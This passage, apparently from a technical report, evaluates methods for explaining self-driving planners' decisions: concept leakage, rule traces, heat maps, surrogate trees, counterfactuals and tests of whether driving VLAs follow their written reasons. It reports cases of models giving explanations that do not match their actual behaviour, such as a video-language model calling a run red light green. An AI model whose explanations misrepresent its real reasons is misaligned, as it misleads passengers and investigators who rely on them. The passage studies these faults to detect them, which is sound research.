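The table above shows how this might go wrong. Suppose there is no cyclist, and the classifier gives "hold speed" a cyclist score of 0.3 and "slow down" a score of 0.1. If any score below 0.5 counts as "no cyclist", the classifier is correct for both actions. But the reward layer multiplies the difference of 0.2 by 3, which adds 0.6 in favour of slowing down. That difference might reflect brake lights further up the road, which the planner has no concept for. The car would then slow because the brake lights affected the cyclist scores, while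 the display correctly reports that there is no cyclist.

Researchers call this leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it with mutual information, written I, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a concept with true value c, predicted score ĉ and final decision y, their leakage score is

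leakage = [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y), or zero if that is negative,

where H(y) is the total uncertainty about the decision. The score is above zero when the predicted concept reveals more about the decision than the true concept could.

Leakage can be invisible in accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on the same artificial task. Their concept accuracies were 99.3% and 99.5%, and their task accuracies were 99.0% and 99.1%. The researchers then replaced the predicted concept scores with the true values, which should not hurt a model that uses concepts as their names suggest. The first model did as well as a decision layer trained on true values from the start. The second fell 30 percentage points short of that standard because it had been relying on information that the true values did not contain.

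Parisini and colleagues identify several conditions that encourage leakage, and CW-Net appears to meet at least two. One is a score that can hold more information than its concept, such as a continuous number for a yes-or-no fact. The other is a set of concepts too small to determine the decision. When the researchers removed concepts from their datasets, leakage rose in 14 of 15 kinds of model. A list of named situations is unlikely to contain everything a planner needs to choose among 146 trajectories.

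The preprint's results support this. CW-Net's labels are often wrong, yet it nearly always chooses the same trajectory as the original planner, so its scores must contain most of the information the original reward layer used. The labels also appear to describe whole scenes rather than individual candidates. All 146 trajectories in a scene with a cyclist have the same label, so the label cannot help the planner choose between them. The choice depends entirely on how the scores differ between candidates, and those differences cannot be checked against the labels. The model may still have learned sensible differences, such as a higher cyclist score for a path that passes closer to the bicycle, but neither the accuracy figures nor the driving scores can show that it has.

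### Testing for leakage

A development team can test for leakage before trusting the concept names. One test, from *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), is to shuffle the concept labels among the training examples, so that they carry no information about their scenes, and retrain the model. If a CW-Net trained on shuffled labels still matched the original planner about 94% of the time, the concepts' meanings would have little effect on its driving. In that paper's image classification experiments, a model whose decision layer takes continuous concept scores as input leaked strongly.

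Another test is to round the scores. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compares how well continuous and rounded scores predict the model's output. A large drop in accuracy after rounding shows that the fine differences between scores matter. Some drop is almost inevitable in CW-Net, since even seven yes-or-no concepts have only 128 combinations, too few to give 146 candidates different rewards, so the team would need to look at which decisions changed. If rounding the cyclist score alters the car's behaviour on streets without cyclists, the score's name is misleading.

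The most direct test is the one Parisini and colleagues used, which replaces predicted scores with true values. But if the labels describe only scenes, every candidate trajectory would receive the same values and therefore the same reward. Each candidate would first need its own labels. For many concepts, a program could produce these from recorded positions, for example by marking each trajectory that passes within two metres of a cyclist. Such labels would also be better for training, because the classifier could learn from them what should differ between paths.

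Some designs reduce leakage by restricting the concepts a model can use. MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* describes an image classifier that bases each prediction on at most five concepts, which are taken from what the original network had already learned. It was more accurate than other concept models on images of birds and skin lesions, but less accurate than networks with no concept layer. Its developers still regard leakage as unsolved.

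### The case for tolerating some leakage

Kenny and colleagues could reply that some leakage is acceptable. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that the list of concepts is nearly always incomplete in real tasks. A model that uses only the listed concepts then performs badly, so developers should let the missing information leak through and control how it does so.

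His main example identifies bird species from 22 concepts, which are too few for the task. A model without leakage got 47.6% right, and a model with the same concepts plus 500 unnamed channels got 73.3%. The second model still used the concepts much as the first did. When he listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, the two models shared 4.31 of the five on average. Two copies of the leak-free model, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.45.

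During training he repeatedly set the concepts to their true values and penalised the model if it then got the species wrong. This taught it to respond properly to the named concepts. Without that penalty the overlap fell to 2.01. So leakage can be harmless when changing a concept still has the effect its name implies, and training can encourage this.

The argument is a persuasive defence of concept layers, but it doesn't show that a named concept triggered the braking. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a leaky model explains its decisions only in part. He also does not resolve the concern that leakage helps a network learn shortcuts that fail in unfamiliar conditions, arguing that all neural networks have this problem. The concern matters for a planner because it will meet such conditions. Parisini and colleagues are stricter, and advise against a concept-based approach when the available concepts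 cannot support the task.

A team can test whether CW-Net's leakage is harmless by changing its concept scores. If raising the "close to cyclist" score for a path makes the planner avoid that path across many scenes, the name fairly describes the score's effect. Until a team has shown this, an engineer can use the displayed concept as a lead to investigate, but under the specification in the previous section, the module could not present it to a passenger as the cause of the car's behavior.

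### Planners that reason over written rules

Leakage arises because a network learns what its concepts mean. In a rule-based planner people write the definitions, so the terms in its decisions have fixed meanings. Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, describe the scoring formula of a well-known planner of this type, PDM-Closed. In outline,

score = collision × drivable area × minimum progress × (weighted sum of time to collision, direction, speed, progress and comfort).

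Any term outside the brackets can veto a trajectory. If a trajectory leads to a collision, its collision term is zero, which makes the whole score zero however comfortable the ride. Suppose the terms inside the brackets come to 7 for holding speed, which would hit a van, and 3.2 for braking, which would avoid a collision. The final scores are 0 and 3.2, so the car brakes. To explain the choice, the module sets the collision term for holding speed back to one. Holding speed would then have won by 7 to 3.2, so the car braked because of the predicted collision.

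A rule trace is a record of this kind, showing which rules applied, which ones the chosen trajectory met or broke, and which determined the choice. It can cover traffic law as well as collisions. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys ways of writing traffic rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. Some versions also measure the margin by which a trajectory keeps or breaks a rule. For example, German drivers use a rule of thumb that the gap to the car in front, in metres, should be at least half the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h the gap should be at least 50 metres, so a car with a gap of 42 metres breaks the rule by 8 metres.

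Rules also conflict. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, the car must either wait behind it or cross a solid line. Manas and colleagues describe "rulebooks", which rank the rules so that the planner can break a less important one to keep a more important one. They also describe rules with written exceptions, such as permission to cross the line carefully to pass a stalled vehicle. In either case, the trace can record which rule the car broke and what justified it. That record directly answers a contrastive question, and an investigator or a court can examine it.

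The usual objection to hand-written rules is that they work badly outside the situations they were written for. *TrafficSignBench* (2026), for example, describes rule-based planners as interpretable but hard to scale. Ghosh and colleagues give reason to doubt how far this objection holds. They extended PDM-Closed so that it could change lanes, replan when its path was blocked, and relax the rules on driving direction and drivable area to get round an obstruction. On a set of difficult simulated scenes, the extended planner scored 80.5, against 75.2 for the original and 70.8 for the best purely learned planner they tested. But the scenes had been selected because PDM-Closed did badly on them, which favours a planner built to fix its weaknesses. Ghosh and colleagues still expect rules to fall short where driving depends on social conventions or unclear rights of way.

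Coverage is also limited, since most of the research that Manas and colleagues surveyed encodes only part of the traffic code, such as the rules for motorway driving. Many laws are also vague, so somebody has to choose a number for a "sufficient" distance, and the trace will show that number as though it were the law.

### Combining rules with learned planners

Several recent systems try to combine a learned planner with rule-based explanations. They differ in whether the rules determine the decision.

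In *Commit2Drive* (2026), one network normally chooses a driving decision and a second turns it into a trajectory, but developers can add rules that make the decision instead. In one simulated run, the rules made 7,375 of 26,209 decisions, and the trajectory followed all but three of them. The reason for each of those decisions is that a particular rule applied, but the reasons for the other 72% are still inside a network. The overall driving score fell slightly with the rules on, from 53.1 to 51.6, although the experiment was meant to show that rules could be added, not that these two were good.

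*Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) describes a planner that outputs a trajectory and a "pressure" value for each of six rules, including comfort. During training, the researchers calculate how strongly each rule's cost pushes on the trajectory, and a small extra network learns to estimate this. On the road, the system reports the network's estimates without doing the calculation. The planner is frozen while the network learns and does not use the network's output. So although the explanation arrives with the trajectory, it is closer to a post-hoc explanation than to a trace and needs the same testing.

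*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) uses rules only during training. It records the reasoning of rule-based planners in simulation and trains a VLA on that reasoning and the matching trajectories. The recorded reasoning explains how the planners made their decisions, but the trained model's explanations, like any VLA's text, may not reflect how it makes its own.

### What a rule trace cannot establish

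A rule trace, like the cost terms of a classical planner, can describe the software's decision accurately and still misrepresent the street, because it depends on the objects that perception reports. Missing objects are harder to notice than misidentified ones, because the trace doesn't mention them. TechRadar's *Self-driving cars aren’t the challenge* mentions reports that a self-driving car entered a taped-off crime scene in London. If a rule-based car did this because it had failed to detect the tape, its trace would show a legal drive along an open road. The simulated comparison by Ghosh and colleagues doesn't test for such perception errors, since the simulator gives the planners map elements and objects directly. An explanation module that uses rule traces should therefore store the sensor data and the detector's confidence with each trace, so that engineers can check what the rules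 were applied to.

The TechRadar article argues that vehicles should combine machine learning for perception with explicit rules, so that people can trace decisions to those rules. Ian Horrocks, the Oxford computer scientist who wrote it, has a commercial interest in the idea. He co-founded Oxford Semantic Technologies, which sells rule-reasoning software and which Samsung later bought (Oriel College, *Oxford Semantic Technologies acquired by Samsung Electronics*). The article states his role at the company. A month before it appeared, Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI* reported that the company was working with Ignite, a venture of the car-parts supplier Forvia Hella, on a product to help manufacturers show regulators that their vehicles obey traffic law. In that report, Oxford Semantic Technologies' chief executive said the software lets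 people see exactly why a vehicle acts as it does.

That is true only if the rules choose the action. Horrocks describes the rules as a supervisory layer that monitors and validates what the vehicle does. Suppose a learned planner slows down near a school and the supervisor confirms that the new speed is legal. The planner may have slowed for a parked van, and the supervisor would still have approved. The supervisor's record is good evidence that the car obeyed the law, but it explains the car's behaviour only when the supervisor rejects a trajectory and forces a different one.

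## Explaining a decision after it has been made

Concept layers and rule traces require a team to build or rebuild the planner. A team that buys its planner from a supplier, or already has one on the road, may be unable to do that. It can still use a post-hoc method, which leaves the planner unchanged. The main options are heat maps, stand-in models, counterfactual explanations and commentary from a separate language model. All of them can give a convincing but wrong account of how the planner works, so their value depends on how well they do in tests designed to expose such errors.

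### Heat maps

A heat map colours the camera image according to how much each part mattered to the decision. The simplest kind uses the size of the gradient, |∂s/∂x|, which measures how strongly a steering output s responds to a tiny change in a pixel value x. One backward pass through the network gives this number for every pixel. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, does a similar calculation at a late layer of the network and produces a coarser map. Other methods, which need no access to the inside of the network, cover parts of the image, run the planner again and measure how far the trajectory moves.

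Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, developed a covering method for end-to-end planners with six cameras. It divides the images into patches and looks for a set of patches S that meets two conditions. The trajectory should stay close to the original, ŷ, when the planner sees only S, and it should move away when the planner sees everything except S. In simplified notation,

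score(S) = a × ‖ŷ(without S) − ŷ‖ − b × ‖ŷ(only S) − ŷ‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two trajectories and a and b are weights. The search adds patches in order of how much they raise the score.

To check the resulting maps, the researchers removed the highest-ranked patches first and measured how well the trajectory still matched the original. On the BridgeAD planner, the average match (lower is better) was 0.210 for the new method and 0.424 for RISE, which covers random parts of the image. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its search optimises nearly the same quantity. Images with blank patches are also unlike anything in the planner's training data, so the blanks themselves may change the trajectory. Each map took between 3 and 21 minutes to compute, depending on the planner, which is far too slow to answer a passenger's question.

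Even an accurate heat map shows only which areas influenced the planner. If the area around a van is bright, the planner may have used the van's brake lights, size or position. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, add that such maps highlight only the most prominent of the several factors behind a driving decision. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, considers heat maps a poor way to inform passengers, who would struggle to get a clear message from them.

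A heat map of the image also leaves out the planner's other inputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied a small planner that receives a front camera image, the car's recent motion and a route instruction. They ran 9,000 images through the planner with different combinations of instruction and motion, and measured how much of the variation in its internal features came from each input. The image accounted for 14.3% of the variation on its own and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. The remaining two-thirds came from the route instruction and the motion. The exact shares depend on the combinations the researchers chose. Even so, a heat map for this planner would have bright regions even when the car turned left mainly because of the route instruction.

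### Testing whether a heat map depends on the planner

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a simple test in which researchers replace a network's trained weights with random numbers and compute the saliency map again. The randomised network has learned nothing, so a map that reflects learning ought to change. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but two other popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed. A map can stay the same if the method mostly picks out edges, and an engineer would find neat outlines of cars and kerbs persuasive. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the test to the kind of network that finds cars and pedestrians, and noted that a map cannot help anyone debug the network if it does not depend on the weights.

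*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the images used, so results from one task may not hold for another. When each image held several objects and only one determined the correct answer, Guided Backpropagation passed too. A team therefore has to run the test on its own planner and footage.

The most informative recent results for driving come from Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. They tested a steering model and two models that mark the drivable area and the lane lines. Their method adjusts the pixels of an image until the model's output moves by a set amount, with penalties for large or speckled changes. The resulting map shows how much each pixel had to change, and takes about a second to compute on a data-centre chip.

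When the researchers randomised all of the steering model's weights, the rank correlation between the new map and the original fell from 1.00 to 0.56. The map therefore depends on what the model has learned. But the randomised model's map still ranked image regions in a noticeably similar order, which the researchers attribute to the geometry of the image.

To test the method against a known cause, they then added a small patch to the images and trained one copy of the steering model to steer by the patch's brightness. They trained a second copy on the same images, but with patches that carried no information, so it had to keep using the road. In the test, the two copies' outputs were equally close to the original model's. The map for the first copy put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as chance would, compared with 0.7 times for the second copy. The method therefore detected that the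 first copy was relying on the patch instead of the road, which comparing outputs could not have shown.

The same result shows how imprecise the map is. The patch covered 4.9% of the image, so at 3.5 times chance it received about 17% of the map's total weight. The other 83% fell on parts of the scene that this copy almost ignored. Someone who knew about the patch would see that the map highlighted it, but anyone else could easily have picked out a lane marking or a parked car instead.

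Safaei and colleagues also checked whether the maps were repeatable. Starting the search from slightly different images gave similar maps each time, with an average rank correlation of 0.82 for the steering model and above 0.9 for the drivable-area and lane-line models. They also used both their own method and plain gradients to estimate how far each model's evidence shifted between a real scene and a simulated copy. The two methods' estimates agreed well for drivable area, with a rank correlation of 0.874, but poorly for steering (0.128) and lane lines (0.109). A steering map can therefore be stable without being right. The models tested were also fairly simple, not full planners.

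### Stand-in models

A stand-in model, usually called a surrogate, is a simple model that a team trains to copy the planner's decisions. It is often a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For example, a tree might predict braking if there is a stopped vehicle within 20 metres and the car is travelling faster than 30 km/h. To train the tree, the team describes each recorded frame with named quantities, such as the car's speed, and labels it with what the planner did. The tree provides a general rule that would produce this behaviour. Such a rule is more useful to an engineer or a regulator than to a passenger.

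Stand-ins have the same weakness as imitation learning, since a small error can lead to situations that the recordings do not contain. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by letting the tree act as well. The original system supplies the correct decision for each situation the tree reaches, and the researchers add these cases to the data and refit the tree. Ordinary trees are also limited to a few actions, while a planner's outputs are continuous. *ORCAID* (2026) replaces the single action with a formula, so a rule can state how hard the system brakes as the gap closes.

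Researchers measure a stand-in model by its fidelity, the share of decisions on which it agrees with the original. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), a decision tree reached 81.3% on a toy problem about driving a car up a hill. Such a percentage means little unless the reader knows how often the original model chooses each action.

Suppose a planner brakes hard in 200 out of 10,000 frames. Tree A never predicts hard braking. Tree B predicts it in 400 frames and is right in 150 of them.

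| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-braking frames it gets right | 0 of 200 | 150 of 200 |
| Other frames it gets right | 9,800 of 9,800 | 9,550 of 9,800 |
| Overall agreement | 98% | 97% |
| Average of the two success rates | 50% | 86% |

A team that chose by overall agreement would pick Tree A, which has the higher fidelity but explains none of the decisions people will ask about. Tree B correctly predicts three-quarters of the hard braking, but most of its braking predictions are false alarms, so its rule for braking is still too broad. Both problems are visible only when agreement is measured separately for each kind of manoeuvre.

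A tree can also agree with the planner for the wrong reason, because it can use only the quantities that the team gave it. If the planner responds to brake lights, and the data has a column for cones but none for brake lights, the tree will probably use cones instead. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) describes an additional check called internal fidelity, which compares how much each input affects the output of the stand-in and of the original. This is straightforward when both models use the same inputs, but an end-to-end planner works from pixels, and a tree built on pixels would be hard to read. This may be why Atakishiyev and colleagues' table of visual explanation methods for end-to-end driving lists no study that translated a whole driving network into a more interpretable model.

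*From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary* (Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues, 2022) shows that generated explanations can be less accurate for rare manoeuvres such as lane changes. The researchers fitted a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to 2,755 annotated frames from drives around London. It predicted the car's action correctly 75% of the time, but did worse on lane changes than on stopping and moving. In one clip, the car changed to the right lane, but the forest classified this as moving straight ahead, and the generated explanation was that the light was green. Of 20 people who judged the explanations, an average of 14 rated those for stops as correct, compared with 2.3 for right lane changes.

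The 75% may also be too high, because the researchers split individual frames at random between training and testing, so nearly identical frames from the same video could appear in both. Since a driving instructor drove the car, the forest models his decisions rather than a planner's.

### Counterfactual explanations

In the counterfactual tests described earlier, engineers remove an object they suspect influenced the decision, such as a traffic cone. A counterfactual explanation instead comes from an automatic search, which starts without a suspected cause and looks for the smallest change to the scene that would have altered the decision. The module then reports the result, for example that the car would have driven on if the van ahead had not been there. This directly answers a contrastive question such as "Why did it stop and not go?"

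Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, give the usual formula. The search minimises

λ × (distance from the desired decision) + (distance from the original image),

where λ sets the balance between the two. The new image must be valid, meaning that the decision really changes, and close to the original. It must also be plausible to a person, and the formula does nothing to ensure that.

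Suppose three edits each change a planner's decision from "stop" to "go", so the first term is zero for all of them. Deleting the van changes 30% of the image, dimming its brake lights changes 1%, and adding invisible noise changes 0.1%. The search returns the noise because it is the smallest change. Oueslati and colleagues warn that this often happens, because neural networks are highly sensitive to tiny patterns that mean nothing to people. The noise does change the planner's decision, which might interest a security engineer, but it doesn't explain why the planner decided to stop.

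Researchers therefore use image generators to limit the search to realistic scenes. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe two such methods for driving, STEEX, which changes the style of a scene but keeps its structure, and OCTET, which can also move objects. *SAFE* (2023) uses a heat map to decide where to edit. In one scene it changed "stop" to "go" by fading out the vehicle in front, which is a clear and useful answer. In another it faded out a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle, and also turned a street sign into a green traffic light. Any one of those changes might have been enough, so readers can't tell from the picture which one the planner was responding to. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) warns that unnecessary details in generated images mislead people about what a model relies on.

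Engineers can reduce this problem by changing one thing in an image at a time. Gagvani and colleagues used an image-editing model to make single changes, such as adding a stop sign, while keeping the car's recent motion and route instruction the same. Any difference inside the planner then had to come from changes to the image, including any the editing model made by accident.

It is also unclear how much these explanations help people. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study, not about driving, in which 20 crowd-workers preferred the explanation with the smallest measured change only 63.81% of the time. *ACTER* (2024) showed people simulated motorway crashes and explained which earlier actions would have avoided them. These counterfactual explanations did not make non-experts better at diagnosing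 or correcting the failures.

Some newer systems generate video of what would have happened if the car had acted differently. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) defines the task as predicting what the car's camera would have recorded if the car had, for instance, braked earlier, with everyone else behaving in a predetermined way. The prediction could help show whether a crash was avoidable, but it doesn't explain why the planner didn't brake.

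### Commentary from a separate language model

Sentences are the easiest explanations for passengers to use. The common way to produce them is to train a language model on driving clips paired with human-written explanations. BDD-X, from 2018, is a well-known dataset of such pairs.

Such training adjusts the model to make the person's sentence as probable as possible given the video, written p(sentence | video). The problem is that this objective does not include the planner. If one planner brakes for a cone and another brakes identically for the brake lights beyond it, the two videos are the same, so the language model produces the same sentence for both and is wrong about at least one. A larger model or more training commentary would improve its predictions of what a person would say, but would not give it any information about the planner. Commentary of this kind will always fail the randomisation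 test, because scrambling the planner's weights and replaying the clip leaves the sentence unchanged.

The alternative is to take the reasons from the planner's own records, as *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* does with three rule-based planners. The planners sometimes made different choices in matched scenes, and in those cases an explanation that seemed sensible from the scene alone could not be right for all three.

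Commentary from the driver has a related problem, because it describes how that person drives. The instructor in the London study usually said what he had noticed, then what he planned to do, and then made general remarks, for example about the architecture. He picked out whatever seemed most interesting. He once said that he was holding back because his vehicle was large, and that he might have gone ahead in a small sports car. A module trained on such remarks could give the vehicle's size as a reason even if the planner does not use it. Omeiza and colleagues also note that experts can find it hard to explain their own actions.

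A separate language model can get even the visible facts wrong. Atakishiyev and colleagues asked a video-language model, Video-LLaVA, about six driving clips. It answered ordinary questions about three of them correctly. When asked why the car was turning left in a clip where it turned right, it answered that the car was avoiding oncoming traffic. In response to a leading question about another clip, it described a red light that wasn't there. In a clip where the car drove through a red light, its explanation was that the light was turning green. This last error is the most dangerous because it hides a serious fault.

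Six hand-picked clips cannot show how often such errors occur, and newer models may be better at rejecting a false premise. But even a model that correctly reports that the car is turning right has no information about why the planner turned. Atakishiyev and colleagues recommend that a module give no explanation rather than a convincing but fictitious one.

### The case for post-hoc methods

The practical argument for these methods is that they leave the driving system unchanged. *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (2023) describes a stand-in that runs as a wrapper, reading messages the vehicle's software already sends without interfering with the vehicle's control. A team can add, replace or remove such a component without showing again that the vehicle drives safely. Built-in explanations also need testing, as the leakage in concept layers shows.

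Post-hoc methods can also suggest hypotheses that engineers would not have thought of. Motzkus and Bernhard added a sparse autoencoder to existing driving models. This small network re-expresses a model's internal values as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People name each feature by looking at the scenes that activate it most. When the researchers suppressed features associated with errors, the models got better at avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and obeying traffic lights, without retraining. Testing an explanation by changing the model in this way gives much stronger evidence than finding a label that seems to fit.

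Gagvani and colleagues used the same technique and found that turning individual features up or down changed the planned path's position, curvature and braking in predictable ways. Their groups of features also matched the route instruction in 98.3% of scenes, which is less impressive because the planner receives the instruction as an input.

A heat map can be useful even when nobody can interpret it. Yang and colleagues measured how concentrated each map was, both across the six cameras and within each view, and used these measurements to predict whether the planned trajectory would hit a recorded obstacle. Given one scene with such a collision and one without, their method ranked the collision scene as riskier about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions based on the counts and positions of objects in the scene reached only 55–64%. Each map takes several minutes to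 produce, so the method can't warn a moving car, but it could help engineers decide which recordings to examine first.

These are good reasons to give post-hoc tools to engineers, who can test an explanation and discard it if it is wrong, but much weaker reasons to show the explanations to passengers, who cannot check them.

### Checks before showing an explanation to anyone

An engineer looking for leads can start after the first three of these checks. A passenger, investigator or regulator should see a stated cause only after all the checks that apply to the method are complete.

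1. Change the planner but keep the scene. Randomise the planner's weights, or substitute a different planner, and produce the explanation again. If it stays the same, the method is not explaining the planner.
2. Plant a known cause. Train one copy of the model to depend on an added patch and another to ignore it. The method should find the patch in the first copy and not in the second.
3. Repeat the explanation from different starting points and with a second method. If the two methods name different causes, treat both as unconfirmed.
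4. Score rare manoeuvres separately. For a stand-in model, report how much of the hard braking it finds and how many of its braking predictions are false alarms. Use whole drives that played no part in fitting it.
5. Ask about things that did not happen, such as a left turn when the car turned right. A module that answers questions should correct the mistake or decline to answer.
6. Remove the named cause in re-simulation, then put it back and remove an unrelated object of similar size. Suppose that removing the named van prevents the braking in 70 of 100 recorded cases. If removing a parked car elsewhere prevents it in 10, the van is a well-supported cause. If the parked car prevents it in 65, the planner is probably reacting to the editing, and the module should not name the van.

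## Testing whether a driving model acts on the reasons it writes

Commentary from a separate language model has no link to the planner, whereas a VLA writes its reason before it produces the trajectory. The trajectory still may not depend on that reason, because the model can also use the camera images and the car's recent motion.

Suppose a VLA writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian, and then slows. The sentence may have caused the slowing, or the image of the pedestrian may have caused both separately. The car may also have been losing speed already, and the planner continued the trend. A passenger would see the same thing in all three cases. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) argues that a language model's decision can match its written reasoning because a shortcut from the input happens to give the same answer.

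Much of the evidence that VLAs act on their written reasons shows only that the reasons and the trajectory agree. *ORION* (2025), which introduced the VLA of that name, presents example drives in which the trajectory follows the written reasoning, and credits the model with "surprising interpretability". *Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed the sensor input of NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 in eight ways and compared the results in 15,968 cases. The trajectory moved 21.8 metres on average when the written reason changed, and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. However, a disturbance severe enough to change the reason will often change the trajectory too, even if neither affects the other. To find out whether the reason affects the trajectory, researchers have to change the reason and keep everything else the same.

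### Editing the reason and keeping the scene

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, ran this test on four VLAs in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). AutoVLA writes its reasons and then its actions as one sequence. Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5, write one sentence, and a second network then produces the trajectory. ORION answers several questions about the scene and passes its planner a compressed summary instead of the words themselves. The researchers left out OmniDrive because its planner does not use the written reasoning.

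The researchers ran AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from DriveLM, a public dataset, and ran AutoVLA and both Alpamayo models on 349 driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. For each scene, they recorded the reason the model wrote and its trajectory. They then fed an edited reason back into the model, keeping the images, motion history and random seed the same, and recorded the new trajectory. They used five edits.

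| Edit | What the researchers did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Removed the text | An empty space |
| Filler | Replaced it with meaningless text of the same length | Rows of full stops |
| Swap | Inserted a decision from another scene | Slowing for speed bumps becomes accelerating to follow a car |
| Reverse | Had a language model rewrite the decision to contradict the original | Nudging left past a truck becomes nudging right |
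| Negate | Denied the decision with a fixed template | Stopping for a pedestrian becomes driving on because the way is clear |

A network can react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. The researchers therefore also fed in a paraphrase of each reason and subtracted its effect. For scene s and edit T,

effect of T = D(trajectory after T, original trajectory) − D(trajectory after paraphrase, original trajectory),

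where D is the average distance between matching points on two trajectories. If reversing a decision moves the trajectory 0.9 metres and rewording it moves the trajectory 0.2 metres, the effect of the reversal is 0.7 metres. The result is negative when rewording has the larger effect.

To learn what would count as a large effect, the researchers also blanked the cameras and measured how far each model's trajectory moved. The table gives the average effects in metres.

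| Model and scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Reverse | Negate | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
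| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Reversing Alpamayo-1.5's written decision moved its trajectory 0.639 metres more than rewording did. This was the largest response to a change of meaning in the study, and it was 19% of the 3.28-metre shift caused by blanking the cameras. Swapping or negating the decision also had clear effects on Alpamayo-1.5. Alpamayo-R1 responded to the reversal but hardly to swapping or negation, although all three change what the text means.

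AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to losing their written reasons than to a change in the reasons' meaning. Averaged over both models, deleting the reasons or replacing them with filler had 15.65% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while the three changes of meaning had 3.26%. Reversing the decision in ORION's text moved its trajectory no more than rewording the decision did. Both models seem to need written reasons, but the meaning of those reasons makes little difference.

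### How much movement to expect

A model could follow its text completely and still get a low percentage on this test, so the 19% does not mean that text accounts for a fifth of Alpamayo-1.5's decisions. If a car's text changed from nudging half a metre right to nudging half a metre left, a trajectory that fully followed the new text would end one metre from the original. With the gap growing steadily from zero, the average distance would be about half a metre, or 15% of the effect of blanking.

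Changes of speed, by contrast, can move the trajectory a long way. Over 6.4 seconds, a car travelling at a steady 10 metres a second covers 64 metres, while one braking from that speed at 3 metres per second squared stops after about 17. If the trajectory followed even a few edits of that size, they would raise the average well above 0.639 metres. The average is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many edits changed speed and how many changed direction. It also does not measure which way the trajectory moved, so a shift to the left counts the same whether the new text called for left or right.

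A fairer test would compare the car's trajectory with the one the edited text describes. A team could then report how often the car followed the edited text, without having to compare a small change with the loss of every camera.

### Removing the object that the model named

In their other experiment, Manalu and colleagues changed the images and let the model write a new reason. They identified the object cited as the cause in each reason, such as a stopped truck, and used image-editing software to erase it from every camera view. Five people rated three candidate programs, and the chosen one averaged 4.61 out of 5, partly because it also removed shadows, reflections and glare. The researchers discarded cases in which traces of the object remained. The final set covered 157 named objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

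The new reasons no longer described the missing object as present or relevant. This is encouraging because it shows that the text responds to the camera images. The driving did not always change with the text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of its lane. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed about the same.

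The researchers judged these cases by inspection and do not report how far the trajectories moved or how often the text and driving disagreed. The experiment therefore shows that mismatches occur, but not whether they are common. It also does not show how often the named object actually caused the driving, which a passenger or an engineer would want to know.

### Stated direction and driven direction

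Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited reasons with unedited trajectories. In scenes where a model wrote that it would go left or right, they checked which side of its original heading the trajectory ended on. AutoVLA's trajectory matched the direction it wrote in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%) and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes (89%). Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155 scenes (46%) and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49%), about what chance would give.

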